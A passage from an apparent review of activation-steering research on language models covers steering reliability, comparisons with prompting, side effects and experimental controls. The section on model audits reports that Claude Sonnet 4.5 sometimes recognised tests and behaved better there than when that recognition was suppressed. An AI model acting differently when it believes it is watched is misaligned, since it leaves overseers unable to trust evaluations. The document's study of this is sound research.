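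Counting makes layers comparable even though activations grow with depth. Unlike ordinary steering, step 4 changes xᵢ by an amount that depends on its current value. When xᵢ is negative, this can move it in the wrong direction. For example, if xᵢ is −1 for good answers and −2 for bad ones, γᵢ is positive because the value for good answers is higher. With γᵢ = 0.5, the method turns −1 into −1.5, which is closer to the value for bad answers.

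AUSteer nevertheless did well in the reported tests. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of common-sense and arithmetic questions, with the better of two AUSteer versions shown for each model.

| Model | No steering | Inference-time intervention | CAA | AUSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.01 | 58.97 | 58.47 | 61.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.21 | 81.17 | 81.11 | 83.96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.64 | 80.16 | 80.63 | 83.21 |

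Feng and colleagues also tested a version of AUSteer on Gemma 2 that adds a fixed amount to each chosen number, its mean difference, instead of scaling it as in step 4. Accuracy fell from 83.96% to 82.05%, still 0.94 points above CAA. So AUSteer keeps about a third of its lead over CAA when it adds a fixed vector to a few well-chosen numbers, and the other two-thirds depends on adapting the edit to each input. The tests measure correct answers rather than traits such as sycophancy, so the best method for improving accuracy may not be the best for steering traits.

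## Checking whether a steering vector works

Most of the results in the last section are averages, so they don't show which inputs a vector fails on. They also don't show whether a written instruction would have worked better, or what else the vector changed. Researchers have examined these questions since 2024, mostly on small models that anyone can download.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

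Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning its scores into probabilities. They added the vector at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of m. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that it does the opposite.

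The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions had negative slopes. A useless vector would produce negative slopes for about half the questions, since random changes in m would be negative as often as positive. A negative slope means that a larger multiplier would lower m further for that question, but it doesn't always change the answer. If m falls from 5 to 4.8, for example, the target answer is still ahead.

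The format of the answers explained some of this variation. Tan and colleagues made "A" and "B" the target equally often, which keeps the letters out of the vector. Even so, steering worked better towards "B" in a dataset on accepting correction, and better towards "A" in one on whether the model knows it is a language model. Balancing can't prevent this, because later layers may respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter is the target. If the vector raises m by 2 when the target is "B" and lowers it by 0.5 when the target is "A", the average rise of 0.75 looks like success even though half the questions moved the wrong way.

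In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets, training each vector on 250 questions and testing it on 500. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

They also found two predictors of how well steering works that a tester can check before generating any text. Each training question gives an activation difference, and steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

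There is a mechanical reason why agreement should matter. Suppose that each of N questions gives a difference dᵢ of length 1, and the steering vector s is their average. The average cosine between the differences and s is then

(1/N) Σ dᵢᵀs / ‖s‖ = ‖s‖² / ‖s‖ = ‖s‖

so an average cosine of 0.2 produces a vector only a fifth as long as the differences. Braun and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 in most of their experiments, which means that the datasets with scattered differences also got a weaker push. That could explain part of the smaller average effect. It can't explain the questions that moved the wrong way, since a longer vector would presumably push those even further in the wrong direction.

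Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or an answer already filled in. Some vectors for the same behaviour were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well. This is possible because a small edit v changes m by about gᵀv, where g is the gradient of m. If g = (1, 1), the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise m by about 1. So success at steering is poor evidence that a vector is the direction the model itself uses for a behaviour, and two equally effective vectors may have different side effects.

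### Changed prompts and changed models

A steering vector also has to work when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied vectors from the original prompts. Steering generally worked well on the same datasets as before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but its effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem for anyone who wants steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

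The two models largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer (a rank correlation of 0.77), so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Two models are few for a claim about models in general, and a larger study of other methods found big differences between them. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They didn't test mean-difference vectors such as CAA's. Two of their three methods use vectors that should make a model perform a task without worked examples in its prompt:

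- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, recorded while the model reads prompts with worked examples. The model adds it to an activation.
- A task vector is the activation that such a prompt produces at one layer. It replaces the model's activation instead of adding to it, much as Bau's team forced units in an image generator to a fixed value.

Da Silva and colleagues tested steering on 11 tasks, including finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which steering reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five worked examples.

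| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The middle row is optimistic because it takes the best result over eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which makes 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. With only 50 word pairs in each test, some combinations will do well by luck. Even so, nearly half the cases fell short of 90%. The best layer also varied between models and tasks, so settings that work in one model are only a starting point for another.

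### Steering against prompting

Users can often get the behaviour they want by asking for it, so a steering vector needs a prompt as its baseline. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the two on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The goal is to bring a given concept, such as baseball, into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean

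3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. One that repeats "baseball" forty times scores nothing, however strongly it expresses the concept.

Prompting averaged 0.894, mean-difference vectors 0.239, and vectors from sparse autoencoders 0.165. The prompting result seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used its own steering prompts for the larger model and reported a score close to the original.

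A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild a language model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Each number is called a feature and has its own vector d, which the SAE multiplies by the feature's value z when it rebuilds the activation. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents, as with GANSpace's components. To steer, a researcher can set the feature to a chosen value α and keep whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Because the rebuilding step is linear, this amounts to

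h → h + (α − z)d

The edit follows a fixed vector, but its size depends on how active the feature already is.

The SAEs scored poorly partly because of how their features were chosen. A feature can respond reliably to a concept in the input and still have little effect on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the SAE score on the 9-billion-parameter model. With these features, the SAE beat every other method that edits activations at one of the two layers, and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at the other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

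In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. Their SAE vectors steered almost as well as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) of the model's weights, but not as well as prompting. But besides changing the labels, they tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench uses one strength for all. They also kept only features that had passed a filter for steering ability, so their concepts were easier to steer than a random selection.

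Tuning the steering strength for every feature takes many trial runs. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the relative positions of the features' vectors partly predict the strength each feature needs. The strongest rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.55, so the prediction can narrow the search but not replace it.

Other researchers trained the vector itself. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It greatly narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) then reported that A-PSR, a method trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, beat prompting in two AxBench tests. A-PSR acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

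### The same comparison with side effects counted

AxBench's score covers only three properties of an answer. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They also measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to requests for harmful content. For each measure, they subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's, so a positive number is a loss. They then rescaled eleven of these losses and averaged them.

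A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than prompting. But no method that edits activations had a stronger effect than the main prompting baseline without a larger average loss of ability. This result depends on giving every measure equal weight. Some steering methods beat prompting on individual abilities, so someone who needs the model only for arithmetic, for example, might choose differently.

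Yang and colleagues also steered the smaller model with prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the changes for six of the methods, on a scale of 0 to 2. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
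| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| FLAS, which follows a curved path | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

In English, the prompt raised the concept score by 8.6 points for each point of relevance lost, compared with 2.7 for A-PSR and 1.2 for the mean difference. In other languages, the mean difference kept its full effect on the concept but reduced relevance and fluency by more than twice as much as in English. Measuring only the concept would have made the transfer look perfect.

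The full table omits ten of the 23 methods because they raised the AxBench-style score by less than 0.1. Both ways of choosing SAE features are among the ten. So is AUSteer, Feng and colleagues' method, which did very well on common-sense and arithmetic questions. AUSteer may be better at improving answers that a model can already nearly give than at introducing a new subject.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage on these tests because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions, and a steering prompt is an instruction. Steering has advantages that an average score doesn't capture. A user can adjust its strength continuously, which is hard to do with words. Suppressing a concept with RePS also worked against hostile prompts that defeated an instruction to avoid the concept. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that adding steering to a prompt made models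 follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, though some models became less coherent.

### Strength and unintended changes

Side effects generally grow with steering strength. In AxBench, answers followed the instruction less well as the strength rose, and Yang and colleagues saw the average loss rise along with the effect for nearly every method with adjustable strength. A result at one strength can therefore make any method look good or bad. Comparing methods across the whole curve of side effects against the intended effect is more informative.

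Mean differences and other vectors computed without training had worse curves than vectors learned by gradient descent. You would expect this if the methods without training don't penalise damage to the text.

Some weak edits improved scores for abilities they didn't target. Any small disturbance might conceivably do that, so Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors. The improvements disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests another case of entanglement, where the concept's direction overlaps with directions that affect the other ability. A weak vector that happens to improve a safety score could just as easily worsen it if reversed.

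A steering vector can raise the intended score through a side effect. Feng and colleagues improved Llama 2's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by changing one number in an attention head. To explain the gain, they showed that raising this number makes the token "yes" more likely on a question whose answer is yes. But yes is the more common answer in BoolQ, so a vector that pushed every answer towards yes could also raise accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no would distinguish better reading from a general bias towards yes.

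### Why perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independence

InterFaceGAN's conditional manipulation removed side effects by making one direction perpendicular to another. This made sense in the latent space Z, where the codes vary equally in every direction, but language models have no such space.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary angles are the wrong test. A model scores each word by taking the dot product uᵀh, where h is the final activation and u is a vector for that word. Now take any invertible matrix A, and replace u with Au and h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh. The new score is

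(Au)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀh = uᵀh

so every probability stays the same. The angles do not. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), it turns the perpendicular word vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. Two models that produce identical text can therefore disagree about which concepts are perpendicular.

Park, Choe and Veitch replace the ordinary dot product of two concept directions x and y with

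⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ y

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary. Under the change above, this matrix becomes A Cov(u) Aᵀ, and

(Ax)ᵀ (A Cov(u) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Ay) = xᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ y

so the new measure is the same in both models. They propose that concepts which can vary freely, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular in this sense. In Llama 2 7B, most such pairs nearly were. The measure comes from the word scores at the end of the network, however, and most steering happens in the middle layers.

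A small example shows how ordinary projection can go wrong. Suppose that an activation is

h = s₁(1, 0) + s₂(1, 1)

where s₁ is the amount of honesty and s₂ the amount of politeness. Adding (1, 0) raises honesty by 1 and leaves politeness alone, so it is already a perfect honesty edit. But its cosine with the politeness vector is 0.71. Someone who "corrects" it by removing its component along (1, 1) gets

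(1, 0) − ½(1, 1) = (½, −½)

which adds 1 to honesty and subtracts ½ from politeness. The projection has created the side effect it was supposed to prevent. The direction to check against is the one that reads politeness from an activation, here (0, 1), and the original edit is perpendicular to that. In practice the reading direction comes from a probe, which has errors of its own, so the tester still has to measure politeness in the generated text.

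### Behaviours without a single straight direction

Projection and steering both assume that a property has the same direction everywhere. Tan and colleagues point out that earlier evidence for this came mostly from inputs like those used to find the direction. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so a vector that works on similar inputs could still fail on different prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable because a single vector is too simple for many behaviours. The scattered activation differences are consistent with that explanation, but also with a dataset that mixes several behaviours under one name, or a model that barely represents the behaviour.

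The evidence is clearer for a few concepts. Engels and co-authors (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Changing a day's position on the circle changed a model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

No fixed vector can mean "one day later" on a circle. If day k is at

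(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps lead back to the start, so they add up to zero, and so does their average. The mean-difference method would return no vector at all, even though the representation is perfectly regular. Turning the activation by a seventh of a circle would work for every day.

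Methods that follow curved paths should help with such cases, but the evidence for broader behaviours is mixed. FLAS trains a network to choose the direction of movement at each point. In Yang's table, it expressed concepts far more strongly in English than the mean difference did, but lost more than half of that effect in other languages. Its advantage in English may come from the trained network rather than the curved path. ODESteer allows a fairer test, because Yang and colleagues ran it both with several small steps and with a single step. Both versions raised the overall score by less than 0.1 on the smaller model, too little to show whether the extra steps help.

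A-PSR, which uses learned directions and varies their strength by token, did better than FLAS in both settings. In face editing, too, most of StyleFlow's benefit came from adapting the edit to each face, and only a little came from following a curved path.

### Failures that faces and text share

Balancing the examples fixed White's smile vector, but it didn't make CAA steer equally well towards both answer letters. Face editors may have a similar problem that nobody has measured. For example, a smile vector might work better on women than on men even after balancing.

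Applying a direction too strongly also causes different problems in faces and text. The face usually stays realistic but becomes a different person, so an editor needs a face recogniser or a careful eye to notice. A language model may produce broken sentences, which are obvious, or a fluent answer that ignores the question, which is harder to catch. AxBench therefore scores relevance and fluency separately.

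Shen's team used the same predictor to choose the training faces and to score the edits. AxBench does nearly the same, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training answers and the steering prompts, and a model from the same family judged the results. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training answers and GPT-4o-mini to judge, which is safer. But they chose each method's steering strength on the same English prompts they reported results for, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the results.

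Scoring formulas also need checking. Da Silva and colleagues re-examined DoLa, which tries to make models more factual by comparing word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. The original study treated the difference as a log-probability, which can favour answers of a certain length. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa had appeared to raise the first Llama model's score from 0.41 to 0.64. With proper probabilities, the score with DoLa was 0.52, and DoLa barely improved most newer models.

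### Steering in model audits

Developers also use steering before release to test how a model would behave if one of its internal states were different. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Claude sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test. When researchers suppressed the internal representations of that recognition, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. This suggests that ordinary testing had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it would be in real use.

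For an audit, a positive result is much more informative than a negative one. If suppressing a representation changes behaviour, but applying random vectors of the same size doesn't, the representation probably matters to that behaviour. If nothing changes, the vector may be ineffective, as CAA's vectors are on many inputs. The 2026 audit of downloadable models failed to recover an "evil" vector from some models using its usual prompts, but this doesn't show that those models lack the trait.

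### Controls for a steering experiment

- **Random vectors.** Add several random vectors of the same length at the same layer and positions. Also compute a vector from shuffled labels, as Yang and colleagues did, since it lies in directions in which activations really vary. With 250 pairs, shuffling leaves a vector only about a sixteenth as long as a typical difference, so stretch it to match.
- **The reversed vector.** Subtract the vector as well as adding it. An effect that goes the same way both times probably comes from disturbing the model.
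- **Results for each input.** Report the share of inputs that move the wrong way, and remember that a useless vector scores about 50%.
- **Separate results by answer format.** Balance A and B, or yes and no, then check that steering works for both.
- **Held-out prompts.** Include new wordings, conflicting instructions, other languages and open-ended questions. Choose the layer and strength on a different set.
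- **A prompt as the baseline.** Compare it with steering at equal effect on the target, and put as much work into writing the prompt as into tuning the vector.
- **Untargeted abilities and safety.** Measure knowledge, reasoning, bias and refusals at the strength you intend to use, because a weaker setting will understate the losses.
- **An independent scorer.** Use a judge from a different family of models than the one that wrote the training examples, and have people rate a sample without knowing which answers came from the steered model.
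- **A second model.** Repeat the search for a layer and strength there, since the first model's settings may not carry over.
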